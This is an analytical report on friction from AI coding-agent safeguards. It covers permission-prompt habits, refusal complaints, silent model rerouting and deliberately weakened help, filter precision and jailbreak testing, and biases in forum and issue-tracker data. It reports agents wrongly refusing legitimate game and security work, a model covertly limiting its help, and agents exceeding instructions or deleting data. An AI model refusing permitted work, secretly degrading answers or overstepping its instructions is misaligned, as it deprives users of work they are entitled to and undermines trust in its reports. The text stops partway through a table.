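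The evidence on time pressure comes mainly from the interviews. One developer said that, with three hours to deliver something, they read none of the code and only tested that it worked before releasing it. Another often approved requests without much thought when rushing to finish. In the survey, 42% said they sometimes skip the agent's explanation of its reasoning because of time, fatigue or too much information, but the question didn't separate these reasons.

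People are more cautious about some requests than others. In the survey, 77% said they check requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges more carefully, and 82% were more willing to approve something in an isolated environment. Many also set firm limits, with 62% saying they would never give an agent access to sensitive data and 56% saying they would never give it administrator ("root") access.

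These percentages are rough. Salerno and colleagues recruited people through professional contacts, Reddit and social media, which may have attracted those with strong opinions about agents. Even a random sample of 107 would have a margin of error of about 9 points. People may also not notice their carelessness or want to admit it, so the true share who have become less careful is probably higher than 34%.

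### What changes with experience

A separate Anthropic study from February 2026 found that experienced users approve fewer actions individually. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. Among people who had used it for at least 750 sessions, the share was more than 40%, according to jc-aiwiki's summary of the study, *Measuring agent autonomy*.

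Anthropic interprets the increase as growing trust. But it also says, in text reposted in The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), that part of the increase may come from users adjusting a default that made them approve every action. The increase may also partly reflect which users kept using the tool. The data cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by February had averaged about five a day. These heavy users may have been more comfortable with automatic approval from the start.

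Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with about ten sessions, according to the summary. This suggests that some people still supervise the agent but now let it start without asking and step in when something looks wrong. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 69% said they interrupt, redirect or stop an agent when necessary. Interrupting works for a mistake that unfolds slowly, but it's little help against a command that deletes a folder in seconds.

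### Where the evidence agrees

Public posts, surveys and usage data all show people giving agents broad access to avoid interruptions. The user who lost 240 GB had given the agent broad access because of a sandbox problem. In the survey, 40% said they let agents run with little active monitoring. In Anthropic's data, 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission prompts turned off. Also in that data, 62% of users have either turned prompts off or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command, though some in the second group may have exempted only one harmless command.

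Issue trackers and interviews also both show agents doing more than users ask while staying within the limits users have set. Violated instructions were the largest category in Al Hasan and Biswas's data. One of Salerno's interviewees gave an agent access to a whole workspace so it could change one project, and found that it had changed others too. Narrower permissions would have prevented those extra changes, but they would not prevent an unwanted edit to a file the agent needed to change anyway.

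People's survey answers fit less well with the settings they use. Many respondents would never approve administrator access, and 23% would never approve a deletion. But someone who grants full access no longer sees these requests and so cannot refuse them. The July deletions happened under full access. A survey about individual requests can therefore make users look more cautious than their settings allow them to be.

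Only the public reports describe the damage in detail and, occasionally, the frustration that came before it. The survey and interviews are the only evidence of why people approve requests, and usage data are the only evidence of how often they do so or run agents without prompts. However, vendors choose which usage figures to publish. Anthropic published the 97% figure when it announced that it was replacing prompts with automated review, a decision the figure supports.

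None of these sources shows how often friction leads to harm. To find out, someone would have to link each serious loss to the prompts and setting changes that came before it, then compare those sessions with similar ones in which nothing went wrong. Vendors have some of the records needed, but outside researchers don't.

As automated review becomes the default, people will see fewer prompts, and more of the friction will come from blocked actions. At Gusto, a payroll software company, the automated reviewer has denied at least one action in about 10% of sessions since mid-May 2026. Anthropic presents this as evidence that the reviewer is useful and doesn't slow legitimate tasks, but the figure doesn't show whether the denials were correct. At the 0.4% false-positive rate that Anthropic measured for the reviewer's first version, a session with 25 actions, all harmless, would have about a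 10% chance of at least one wrong denial.

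## What do complaints about AI refusals and blocked requests show?

The automated reviewers that are replacing permission prompts judge an agent's next action, while other safeguards judge the user's request. Developers can't override a blocked request or write an exemption for it, so many complain in public instead. Their complaints are good evidence that request-level safeguards interrupt ordinary programming, but most posts omit the details needed to judge whether a particular block was a mistake.

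*An Empirical Study on Challenges for LLM Application Developers* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2024), an early study of the problems people have building on AI models, has no category for refusals. It uses a random sample of 2,364 questions, drawn from 29,057 posted on OpenAI's developer forum up to June 2024. Two annotators built a set of labels from 70% of the sample, then labelled the rest independently, with a kappa of 0.81 for their agreement. The final set has 6 categories of difficulty and 26 subcategories.

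Questions about refusals probably made up a small share of the total, but the paper doesn't give a figure. The "Regulation" category (3.0%) included prompts that broke OpenAI's content policy, but also questions such as whether people may sell the images a model generates. Questions about how the content filter works were counted as conceptual questions, and some refusals may be among the error messages (7.5%). "Security and Privacy" (1.5%) mostly covered leaks of developers' own data rather than refusals.

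The labels fit the period the data cover. The annotators excluded complaints about using ChatGPT and kept those about building with it, and the paper treats filtering mainly as something developers should add to their own products. The data end more than a year before OpenAI first released a model with its full set of cybersecurity safeguards. Later work also has little on refusals. Al Hasan and Biswas were looking for harm, and only 12 of the 547 failures they kept were false refusals.

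By 2026, vendors were withholding help in several ways, and some of them left users with nothing to report.

| What the safeguard does | What the user sees | Case |
|---|---|---|
| A classifier blocks the request | An error message | Claude Opus 4.7, April 2026 |
| The model declines because of an instruction from the vendor | A refusal in the reply | Game projects in Claude Code, October 2026 |
| A less capable model answers instead | A notice, or nothing | GPT-5.3-Codex, February 2026 |
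| The model gives less effective help | Nothing | Claude Fable 5, until June 2026 |

### The count of complaints about Claude Opus 4.7

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 on 16 April 2026, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7, concedes it trails unreleased Mythos* (2026). About a week later, The Register reported that Claude Code's issue tracker had received more than 30 complaints about refusals in April, up from a few a month. SC Media's *Anthropic's Opus 4.7 safeguards reportedly hinder legitimate use, sparking user complaints*, a brief based on that article, says the rise began in October 2025. Users reported blocks on ordinary software development, structural biology, teaching material for a cybersecurity lab and prompts in Russian.

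Claude compiled the count, and SC Media doesn't mention a person checking the issues Claude included or left out. The busiest month had only about 30 issues, so one person could have read them all in an afternoon. Even if only 20 of them were real complaints, that would still be several times the earlier level. But part of the increase could be an artifact if Claude missed older complaints that used different words.

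The cause of the rise is harder to establish. It started six months before Opus 4.7 came out, and the new model was available for only about a week of the period that The Register counted in April. Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026) also describes weeks of complaints on GitHub and elsewhere that the previous model had become worse, and people who are already annoyed may be quicker to report a refusal. The number of complaints is also weak evidence of how often Claude refuses harmless requests, because nobody outside Anthropic knows how many requests there were.

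Reports from people who changed only the model are better evidence that the new model's filter was at fault. Some users reported that Opus 4.7 blocked projects they had worked on with Opus 4.6 for weeks. *Opus 4.7 Part 2*, a review by thezvi, is also useful evidence. It calls the model the most intelligent of its class so far but still mentions "rather strange refusals in places they don't belong", and the reviewer had no obvious reason to exaggerate the problem.

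### One error message, several explanations

Cursor is an AI code editor that sends its users' requests to models from several companies. In the Cursor forum thread *Opus 4.7 "blocked under Anthropic's Usage Policy"*, people who received the same error disagree about what it meant.

The first user was building internal software and got the error on every action. Another, making a web calculator, wrote that it was "clearly a bug". A third, working on a scheduler for an assembly line, said the last blocked message was "hello!". Someone else suspected that Cursor was the cause, because the error seemed to appear when the agent tried to ask a question or open a file.

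A member of Cursor's staff replied that the error came from Anthropic's filter and that Cursor had no influence over it. Opus 4.7 had stricter cybersecurity safeguards, and the filter checked the whole conversation and the code, so it sometimes blocked harmless messages. Something else in the project may have caused the filter to block the greeting, though a bug is also possible. Users could have tested this by sending the same greeting from an empty project, but nobody in the thread reports trying that.

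One user thought the filter had been right. They wrote that they had described the work badly and that their request could have looked like an attempt to build bias into a system. But the error message cited only the usage policy and gave no reason, so this user was guessing too. If Cursor's staff were right that the cybersecurity safeguards were responsible, a concern about bias is an unlikely cause. The same user later wrote that the safeguards seemed "off" after Opus 4.7 repeatedly blocked the message "Go ahead", which approved the model's own plan for a project analyzing surveillance footage.

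Readers of the thread can't tell which of these blocks were false positives, because the posts don't include the code or conversation that the filter processed. Users often have good reasons not to publish a whole project just to show that a block was wrong, though Anthropic could check.

Counting complaints automatically could also produce several errors in this thread. Two of its reports appear as separate threads, *Opus 4.7 is unusable. every request blocked by anthropic usage policy* and *Claude opus 4.7* (2026), so a simple count would include them twice. The second gives the model's name as both Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.7. Cursor's technical details label the error `ERROR_OPENAI`, even though Anthropic blocked the request. The first user said they couldn't switch back to Opus 4.6, but later said this had been their own mistake.

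### When the user sees no block

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for coding agents, on 5 February 2026. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the release's safety document, says OpenAI's safeguards include "routing some high-risk traffic to a less capable model". A week later, a paying user noticed that Codex had become slower and felt different. They turned on detailed logs and found that GPT-5.2, an older model, had completed a request. They described this on the discussion site Hacker News under the title *GPT-5.3-Codex being silently routed to GPT-5.2?* (2026).

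The log is strong evidence that a different model answered, but it doesn't show why. The user suspected the cybersecurity safeguards, and the system card makes that plausible. Other users blamed a bug at OpenAI that had flagged people by mistake. The original poster later wrote that the problem had returned even though they had verified their identity with OpenAI for security work. They also claimed they could tell quickly when it happened, but this is much weaker evidence than the log, since models can slow down for many reasons.

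OpenAI had disclosed that it might reroute requests, but this user learned that it had happened to them only by searching the logs. By April, Codex was showing a notice to users whose requests went to GPT-5.2, according to *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (Vaughan, 2026).

If a request goes to a weaker model without notice, the user will probably complain that the model has become worse. Many people make that complaint anyway. In the April dispute described by Axios, a senior director at the chipmaker AMD wrote that Claude could no longer be trusted with complex engineering, and some users suspected that Anthropic was saving computing power. Anthropic said it had changed how much reasoning Claude Code does by default but denied that computing constraints were the reason. A researcher couldn't tell from posts like these which complaints, if any, were caused by a safeguard.

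Anthropic went further in June 2026 with Claude Fable 5, whose system card said the model would detect requests aimed at developing the most advanced language models and limit its help without telling the user. Willison, who writes a widely read blog about AI tools, objected to a model that "silently corrupts its replies" to slow research that might conflict with Anthropic's goals. After an outcry among researchers, Anthropic told WIRED that it had "made the wrong tradeoff" and would make these safeguards visible.

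Anthropic kept the restriction. From then on, a flagged request went to an older model, Opus 4.8, and the user saw a notice every time, according to the announcement Willison quotes. Programs that used the model directly would receive a reason for the refusal. Anthropic explained that people can probe a visible safeguard to find its limits, so it has to be robust, which takes time. It said an invisible one could be narrower, which let the company release the model quickly "with very few false positives".

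This makes some sense, because a filter whose limits people can map needs a wider margin. Anthropic also told Fortune (2026) that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers. But under the original design, users could not check the "very few" claim, because someone who received a deliberately weakened answer would have seen no sign of it. The criticism came from people who had read the policy, and a search of bug reports for blocked requests would have found little or nothing.

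### Complaints since October 2026

In late October 2026, developers began reporting that Claude Code was refusing to work on games. Constantin (2026) read the reports on GitHub for *Claude Code now refuses to help build copies of existing games*. One came from the owner of Conflict Simulations LLC, who makes digital versions of board wargames for clients who own the games. The owner complained that a blanket rule could not distinguish piracy from commissioned work, and asked for a way for professionals to verify themselves. Anthropic's support bot had told the owner the policy had no exceptions.

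Another commenter disagreed, arguing that the work was no different from any other unauthorized conversion unless the clients held the rights. The objection is fair, because someone can own a copy of a game without owning the copyright. It's unclear from the post alone whether this refusal was a false positive.

The developer also said that Claude had kept working on the projects after the new rule arrived, and refused only when asked whether the rule affected them. Claude refused again in later sessions on the same code, but a commenter suggested that a record of the first refusal might have influenced it. If so, the later refusals are not independent evidence of how the rule affects such projects.

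Anthropic soon confirmed that there was a rule. Addy Osmani of Anthropic explains in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic confirms new Claude Code limits to prevent game cloning* that the company had added two sentences to Claude Code's instructions for Opus 5.5 to stop it recreating other people's games. Days later, Anthropic changed the rule so that Claude would offer to build an original game in the same genre. Osmani said Claude Code had been "pushing back on game projects it should have just built", according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic loosens Claude's game cloning ban*.

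This is unusually good evidence, because the vendor admitted that some of the refusals were mistakes. However, the rule protects copyright rather than preventing dangerous use, and it works through an instruction to the model, not a separate classifier. These complaints therefore provide little evidence about the accuracy of cybersecurity filters. Constantin found complaints about those filters in the same tracker. The filters had flagged one developer's anti-cheat code and another's security review, each for the developer's own game. A count of "refusals" that month would combine two problems with different solutions.

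The most detailed recent complaint about a cybersecurity filter is techtipsy's blog post *Fuck your AI safeguards* (November 2026). techtipsy, an engineer, asked Claude Code to look for easy security improvements in their own product. Claude found a flaw that needed only a one-line fix, but a safeguard stopped it partway through the work. The engineer switched to an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, and it confirmed the flaw, helped fix it and checked the repair.

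The post is angry and gives only one side, but the account is specific, and a cybersecurity filter should allow defensive work of this kind. It also shows a harm beyond the lost time that developers usually complain about, because a less determined developer might have left the flaw in place and the product's users at risk.

### How often do filters block harmless requests?

Vendors can measure how often legitimate requests are refused or blocked much better than anyone who reads complaints, but they have published few useful figures. Anthropic reported a 0.4% false-positive rate for its automated reviewer, but that rate covers an agent's actions, not users' requests.

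In the system card for GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI described its two-stage filter in more detail than most companies do. A fast classifier first flagged conversations about cybersecurity, and OpenAI set it to catch at least 90% of them. A slower reasoning model then checked whether the content was harmful or high-risk. OpenAI tested this second stage on examples that security experts had labelled.

| What the second stage judged | Recall | Precision |
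|---|---|---|
| Users' prompts | 77.8% | 37.1% |
| The model's responses | 88.8% | 24.1% |

About 63 of every 100 prompts and 76 of every 100 responses that the filter flagged were acceptable. OpenAI writes that it accepted low precision to catch more dangerous content, and that the safeguards will sometimes block low-risk use by accident. This supports users who say the filters make mistakes.

The 63% figure doesn't show that the filter blocks 63% of harmless prompts, or that 63% of real blocks are wrong. The test examples were deliberately hard, including attacks that had beaten an earlier version and borderline cases between low and high risk. In everyday use, harmless requests are easier to judge, which should raise precision, but dangerous requests are much rarer, which should lower it.

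Most of the requests a filter flags can be harmless even if it lets nearly all harmless requests through. Suppose 100 of 100,000 requests are dangerous, and a filter catches 80 of those but also flags 0.5% of the harmless ones. It will flag about 580 requests, of which about 500 will be harmless. Its precision, the share of flagged requests that are dangerous, is only 14%, even though 99.5% of harmless requests go through.

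OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, which covers newer models, concedes that the safeguards may occasionally flag legitimate security work but says the company expects them to affect "only a small portion of traffic". It doesn't give a number, and a small share of all traffic could be a large share of security work. If security work made up 2% of requests and a filter blocked half of it, only 1% of traffic would be affected. People who work on security would reasonably find that filter intolerable, even though almost nobody else would notice it.

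A more useful figure would be the share of legitimate security requests that a filter blocks in normal use, estimated from a random sample that experts had checked. Vendors could also report how often users appeal a block and how often the appeal succeeds, though this data would still leave out users who gave up or switched to another model.

### What the filters are meant to stop

The argument for cybersecurity filters is that the same help can be used for defense or attack, and a successful attack could harm many people who have no say in the matter. According to the system card, OpenAI worries most about sustained campaigns for espionage, disruption or large-scale financial gain, in which a capable model could replace skilled people who are hard to find. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first of the company's models to pass its thresholds on all three of its cybersecurity tests, which involved professional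 hacking puzzles, flaws in web applications and attacks on a simulated network. OpenAI stressed that passing did not prove the model could carry out a severe attack, but it added the safeguards because it couldn't rule this out.

On the hard test cases, the filter flagged about three acceptable responses for every dangerous one. That tradeoff is worthwhile if stopping a dangerous response prevents more than three times as much harm as a wrongful block causes. It easily meets that condition when the danger is a major attack and a wrongful block wastes an hour of a developer's time. The case for the filter is weaker if attackers can get the same help anyway, or if wrongful blocks leave real flaws unfixed.

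techtipsy makes both of these objections, pointing out that criminals don't apply for approval and can use models without safeguards. This is persuasive for simple tasks that freely available models already do well, and the one-line fix was apparently such a task. It is less persuasive for the campaigns in OpenAI's threat model, where an attacker would want the most capable model. The strength of the objection therefore depends on how far the unrestricted models are behind, and complaints from people doing routine work can't establish that.

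Attackers may also get past the filter. OpenAI hired testers who spent 1,375 hours looking for methods that would defeat it across a full set of forbidden requests, and they found six that worked completely. OpenAI takes this as evidence that evading the filter requires a lot of effort. But the UK's AI Security Institute needed only about 10 hours to find a method that succeeded on 78% of a set of test requests, with up to 200 tries at each. Skilled attackers could presumably do the same. OpenAI has other defenses, including a record of suspicious activity on each account, so someone who needed 200 tries would risk losing access. The filter probably makes misuse slower and riskier without reliably preventing it.

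### Verified access for security work

OpenAI and Anthropic both try to reduce wrongful blocks by giving more access to people who prove who they are. According to the system card, under OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber program, any logged-in user could at first use GPT-5.3-Codex's advanced cybersecurity abilities, subject to monitoring. People who used the riskier ones often had to verify their identity to keep using them. The program covers work such as authorized attacks on a client's systems and malware analysis. Members can still lose access if they repeatedly ask for help with harmful actions.

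Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program requires more of applicants, according to techtipsy. The engineer objected to waiting several business days, sending an identity document and giving up any special limits on how long Anthropic keeps their data, all without a guarantee of approval. These terms may be reasonable for a security company that needs this access every day, but they don't suit a developer who wants to fix one flaw this afternoon. For a business with confidential code, the data condition may be a bigger obstacle than the wait.

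Approval processes don't always solve the problem either. The Codex user whose requests went to GPT-5.2 said it happened again after they verified their identity. SC Media lists a complaint that an approved exemption didn't work when the user reached Claude through Anthropic's API. The user in the earlier Cursor thread *Cyber blocks* couldn't find the option to apply. These are only three reports, and the first may not have been an error, since OpenAI's rules allow it to keep monitoring verified users. But a more accurate classifier would not help someone who can't find the application form or whose approval doesn't carry over to the program they use.

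## Whose trouble is missing from the record, and what can counts not show?

For a complaint to appear on a forum, someone has to use the product, run into the safeguard and then take the trouble to write about it. The number of complaints in a month is therefore:

reports = users × blocks per user × reporting rate

The *reporting rate* is the chance that a blocked user reports the block. Suppose an AI coding tool has 10,000 users, its filter blocks each of them twice a month on average, and one block in 1,000 leads to a public complaint. That gives 20 complaints a month. A year later, the tool has 30,000 users, and news coverage has doubled the reporting rate to one in 500. Complaints have risen sixfold to 120 a month, but the filter still blocks each user twice a month on average.

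The number of complaints can also stay level while the problem gets worse. If the filter starts blocking people twice as often and they become half as likely to complain about each block, perhaps because earlier complaints achieved nothing, the count stays the same.

Researchers can correct for growth by comparing complaints about the safeguard with other complaints about the same product. If reports of all other problems also tripled, new users probably account for a threefold rise. But this comparison can't distinguish a stricter filter from publicity about it, because both raise only the complaints about the safeguard. The size of the rise helps a little. Complaints about Claude's refusals went from a few a month to more than 30 by April 2026. If blocks hadn't increased, the combined growth in users and the reporting rate would have had to be perhaps tenfold.

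### Who doesn't report

The reporting rate is an average over people who behave very differently, and some of them almost never report anything.

Developers who quietly disable a safeguard have solved their problem and have no reason to post. Close to half of the Android apps subject to the ban on unencrypted connections exempted at least some connections from it, and nobody could have learned that from a forum. Researchers can find such cases by searching code and settings, but only in files that developers publish. Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* that 20% of GitHub projects with settings or instruction files for coding agents keep all of those files out of the repository.

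People who comply without trouble are missing too. Every question about a certificate error comes from someone whose connection failed, so reading more of them can't show how often connections fail. A random sample of projects includes people who had no trouble, as Oltrogge and colleagues' 1.3 million apps did. However, an app with the default settings looks the same whether its developer complied in a minute or spent two days on it.

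Company staff often report problems to an internal help desk or a private tracker, so the developer behind the company firewall might do that instead of posting on Stack Overflow. Company and volunteer work with coding agents may differ greatly, because employers can pay for far more use. Robbes and colleagues cite testimonials that justify spending more than $1,000 a month per developer. They suggest studying open-source projects to which companies contribute heavily. This reaches company developers, but it doesn't show the firewalls, approval rules and confidential code they deal with in their other work.

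Some people give up by dropping the feature, switching to another tool or no longer asking for help. PPC Land's *Stack Overflow drops to 1,442 questions in July* (2026) cites research on 968 posts by new Stack Overflow users, 49% of which met an obstacle such as closure, silence or an unexplained negative score. Someone treated that way may not post their next problem. A vendor can look for sessions that end right after a block, and researchers can survey former users. But a session might also end for an unrelated reason, and former users are hard to find.

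People who write in languages other than English often use other sites. *Are Large Language Models a Threat to Digital Public Goods?* (del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs, 2023), a study of Stack Overflow, uses 58 million posts from the English-language site, over 900,000 from its Russian counterpart and about 300,000 from Segmentfault, a Chinese site. Chinese developers may ask elsewhere, so the smaller count doesn't show that they have less trouble. A mining study can include other languages if it has annotators who read them well, but it can't add together counts from sites whose users have different habits.

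Even among English-language sites, the choice of site affects what a study finds. *Security Concerns in Generative AI Coding Assistants* (2026) compared discussions of GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, across sites. Worries about licensing and attribution were prominent on Reddit and Hacker News but not on Stack Overflow, where people asked about particular pieces of suggested code. Using several sites reveals such differences, but there is no correct way to weight the sites.

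### Duplicates, publicity and moderation

Report counts can overstate the number of separate problems and understate the number of people affected. The Stack Overflow thread on emptying `CURL_CA_BUNDLE` had about 29,000 views but counts as one question. Researchers can also record views and upvotes, though a view doesn't show that the reader had the same problem.

Repeated reports used to be fairly good evidence that several people had independently run into the same problem, but AI tools weaken that inference. In the slides *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026), Stenberg, who maintains the file-transfer program curl, notes that duplicates arise because more than one person runs the same tools on it. Five such reports may contain little more information than one. Grouping reports by underlying cause prevents double counting but doesn't show whether the reporters worked independently.

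News coverage raises the reporting rate. On 11 May 2026, Stenberg wrote that Anthropic's Mythos model had found one vulnerability in curl. According to AISLE (2026), which sells AI security tools, the post prompted a surge in research and reports, and a later curl release fixed a record 18 vulnerabilities. Publicity probably contributed, but Stenberg had already described a doubling of reports in April. Researchers can compare the dates of news stories with jumps in reports, but they can't always tell which came first, because journalists often cover a safeguard after it has started causing trouble.

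Question counts fall when moderators delete old questions. Techzine's *Stack Overflow in freefall* gives 3,862 questions for December 2025. By August 2026, the site's public query tool returned 3,314 for the same month, or 14% fewer. The tool leaves out deleted questions, which probably explains the gap. Researchers can avoid this problem by saving dated copies, but a copy made today won't include questions that moderators have already deleted.

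Maintainers can also move reports from one tracker to another. In *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (2026), Stenberg announced that from 26 October, people should report flaws of low or medium severity in public GitHub issues instead of a private tracker. More than 90% of submissions in recent years had been below high severity. Anyone who counts only curl's public issues will see a jump in late October that doesn't reflect new flaws. Combining counts from both trackers fixes this for curl, which publishes its closed private reports, but many projects don't publish theirs.

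### A case where the denominator is known

GitHub provides a rare example of public complaints alongside a measured error rate. Its post *When protections outlive their purpose* describes social media reports from people who got a "too many requests" error during ordinary browsing. Some had only followed a link to GitHub from another site.

Engineers started with the times and behavior that users had reported. They found the requests in the logs of GitHub's outermost servers and the error in the application's logs, then worked out which protection rules had matched. The protections dated from past attacks and combined technical fingerprints, which are sets of characteristics that help identify the program making a request, with rules about suspicious behavior. Only 0.5% to 0.9% of the requests with a suspicious fingerprint also matched the behavior rules, but GitHub blocked every one that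 did.

GitHub wrongly blocked about 3 to 4 of every 100,000 requests in the hour before engineers removed the outdated rules. The users who complained were right about the problem, but no one could have worked out its size from their posts, because an error rate ten times higher or lower could have produced the same handful.

GitHub calculated the measured rate by dividing the errors by all its traffic, although the problem affected people who weren't logged in, so the rate among them must have been higher. The rate is also per request, not per person. Someone whose browser and behavior matched the rules would probably have seen the error repeatedly, while most people never saw it. GitHub doesn't explain how it decided which blocked requests were legitimate, or give the number of complaints or total requests. If it had handled a billion requests in a day, 30,000 to 40,000 would have been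 wrongly blocked, but nobody outside the company can calculate the reporting rate without the real numbers.

The rules had stayed in place for much the same reason as the exclusions in SigmaHQ's detection rules. Someone had added them in a hurry, and GitHub hadn't consistently set expiry dates or reviewed them afterwards. GitHub's monitoring did not catch the errors. Complaints can therefore be very useful for finding a fault, even when they can't be used to measure it.

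### What happened to Stack Overflow's questions?

Most of the forum evidence on disabled certificate checks comes from Stack Overflow, where developers have almost stopped asking questions. PPC Land reports these totals from the site's query tool:

| Period | New questions |
|---|---|
| 2016 | 2,183,926 |
| 2022 | 1,336,266 |
| 2023 | 788,512 |
| 2024 | 398,648 |
| 2025 | 108,981 |
| January to July 2026 | 12,322 |

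The site received 1,442 questions in July 2026, 99.3% fewer than in March 2014, its busiest month. Le and colleagues found that about 4% of their sample concerned security. If the same share held in July 2026, about 60 questions would have concerned security, and a study of certificate errors alone would have only a few to read.

Even simple counts are easy to misread. In early January 2026, Slashdot's *Stack Overflow Went From 200,000 Monthly Questions To Nearly Zero* put the monthly total at about 300 questions. That figure apparently covered only the first days of the month, since January ended with 2,910. Question totals also don't measure reading, so developers may still be copying old answers.

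AI assistants are the obvious explanation for the fall, but researchers disagree about how much of it they caused. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues compared Stack Overflow with its Russian and Chinese counterparts, where people had less access to ChatGPT, and with two mathematics sites, where ChatGPT was less useful. They subtracted the change on those sites from the change on Stack Overflow, allowing for each site's earlier trend. They estimated that ChatGPT reduced posts by about 16% on average, and by about 25% within six months. The estimate for questions alone was 12%, but its margin of error just includes zero.

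Ibrahim and Zaki (2026) argue in *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* that estimates like this may reflect trends that were already under way. They compared 26 Reddit communities where people ask for information with 90 hobby communities. Posts in the information communities rose by 5.1% relative to the others, and they rule out a fall of more than 3.4%. When they repeated the analysis at 66 dates before ChatGPT existed, they found "effects" as large as the published ones. For example, posts in communities where people ask questions out of curiosity fell by 18% after the launch, but they had already been falling by about 18% a year.

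Poleg, in *Questions Humans Still Ask*, points out that questions on Stack Overflow were declining before ChatGPT, and that a moderators' strike and new rules on AI-written content followed in 2023. This is a good reason to distrust simple before-and-after comparisons. It is less of a problem for the Stack Overflow study, which compared sites over the same weeks and allowed for earlier trends. But that study had only four comparison sites, so anything peculiar to Stack Overflow would end up in its estimate. AI is probably the main reason for the collapse in questions since ChatGPT's release, but the 2023 estimate covers only the first months and doesn't show how much of the later fall to attribute to AI.

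For research on safety friction, it matters more which questions disappeared. Han, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production*, had a language model rate the difficulty of 54,600 Python questions from 2020 to 2025. Basic questions fell from about 33% of the total to 6.7%, while advanced ones rose from 15% to 53.8%. Basic questions disappeared mainly from popular subjects, on which AI models had plenty of training data. Four people had rated 324 questions, and the researchers checked the model against the 124 on which all four agreed, so its ratings may be less reliable on questions that people find hard to classify.

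Knowledge at Wharton's *Will LLMs Replace Coders?* describes a similar result by Neha Sharma and Simin Li, who studied 9.3 million questions. After ChatGPT's launch, questions on existing topics fell by 13.4%, while questions with previously unused combinations of tags rose by 3.9%.

The share of advanced questions can rise even as their number falls. If Han and colleagues' percentages applied to the whole site, the number of advanced questions would have fallen from about 200,000 in 2022 to at most 59,000 in 2025. The people asking have also changed. *Programming Language Co-Usage Patterns on Stack Overflow* (2026) cites research showing that newer users account for most of the decline, and warns that the remaining users may be increasingly expert and unrepresentative.

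Questions about Python certificate errors are basic and concern a popular subject, so they are the kind most likely to have moved to AI assistants. None of these studies counted them separately. If posts about certificate errors have nearly vanished, that is not evidence that the errors have become rarer or that developers handle them better.

Researchers could weight the remaining questions to match the earlier mix of difficulty and subject. That would correct the proportions, but a beginner who still posts on Stack Overflow in 2026 may have little in common with one who asks an assistant. Researchers could also switch to Reddit data, which would come from a site that *The Decline of Online Knowledge Communities* (2026) describes as more resilient, but a series that switches sites can't show a trend.

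### When AI writes the reports

Curl shows how quickly AI can change an issue tracker. The reports concern vulnerabilities in curl rather than frustration with a safeguard, but they pass through the same kinds of systems. Stenberg has documented the changes in unusual detail, including the effects of leaving and rejoining HackerOne, a platform for reporting vulnerabilities:

| Period | Reports | Confirmed as vulnerabilities | Where people reported them |
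|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2025 | Less than half the 2025 rate | Over 15% | Mainly HackerOne, with rewards |
| 2025 | About two a week by July | Under 5% | HackerOne, with rewards |
| February 2026 | Far fewer | Not given | GitHub, no rewards |
| March and April 2026 | About double the 2025 rate | 15–16% | HackerOne, no rewards |
| One week in October 2026 | About ten a day | Not given | HackerOne, no rewards |

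In *Death by a thousand slops* (2025), Stenberg estimated that about 20% of that year's submissions to curl were "AI slop", his term for worthless machine-written reports. Some described functions that didn't exist and crashes that had never happened. Curl stopped paying for reports at the end of January 2026. By April, according to *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), the slop had gone, but there were more reports than ever, and a larger share of them were correct.

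Better AI models are at least as likely as the end of the rewards to explain the change in curl's reports, since maintainers of more than 25 other projects told Stenberg in an informal poll that they had seen the same trend. Curl had also been unusual before the change. Stenberg recalls in a post on ending the rewards that reports to comparable programs at Ruby, Node and Rails had stayed flat or fallen slightly while curl's rose sharply. A study based on curl in 2025 would have overestimated the problem elsewhere, and a slop filter built that year would have been badly out of date by the following spring.

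In *ignore the slop* (2026), Stenberg writes that curl had received hundreds of reports in recent months and that AI had helped with every one. He judged this from the reports' length and wording rather than measuring it. Asking reporters doesn't work well either. LWN, a Linux news site, reports that curl once required them to declare whether they had used AI, but after three or four reports, people stopped admitting it.

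An accurate report may also describe trouble that nobody has had. Stenberg complains that AI models try strange combinations of curl's options that no real program is likely to use. In November 2026, a scanning service from Anthropic, which curl had asked to join, sent one email listing 45 claimed vulnerabilities. In *curl on OSS-Scanner* (2026), Stenberg sorts them into five real vulnerabilities, 36 ordinary bugs, three that were not bugs and one that was completely wrong. The bugs are worth fixing, but a researcher would be wrong to count any of the 45 reports as a frustrated developer.

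The same could happen with reports about safeguards. A developer might ask an agent to file an issue about a blocked command, and the agent would write several hundred confident lines. Those lines might leave out the developer's own account of what they were trying to do, which is usually the most useful part. Researchers could look for evidence that a real task failed, such as a log from a named project, or contact the person who filed the issue. However, logs can be fake, and only some people will answer.

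Software that detects AI-written text is risky to use on individual posts. Ibrahim and Zaki note that detectors are biased against non-native English speakers, so a filter could remove even more of an already underrepresented group. They compared the change in average detector scores between two groups of communities, which cancels out any constant bias. The share of AI-written posts had increased by only 2 to 3 percentage points more in information communities than in hobby communities. Researchers can use this method to check whether AI text is inflating one group's numbers, but not to decide which posts to remove. It also fails if a group's human writers change over time.

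### Mining the work of coding agents

Coding agents leave their own records, including settings files, signed commits and pull requests (proposed code changes). *AIDev* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2026) collects 932,791 pull requests written by five agents up to August 2025. Its detailed data, which includes review comments and code changes, covers only projects with more than 100 stars, GitHub's equivalent of likes. That leaves out 98% of the projects, including most of the small ones where nobody reviews what an agent does.

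Robbes and colleagues set out eight dangers in studying such records and add that older warnings still apply. The best known of those come from Kalliamvakou and colleagues, who published *The promises and perils of mining GitHub* in 2014. Several of the 2014 problems have close counterparts today:

| Problem in 2014 | Counterpart with coding agents | Remedy | What it can't repair |
|---|---|---|---|
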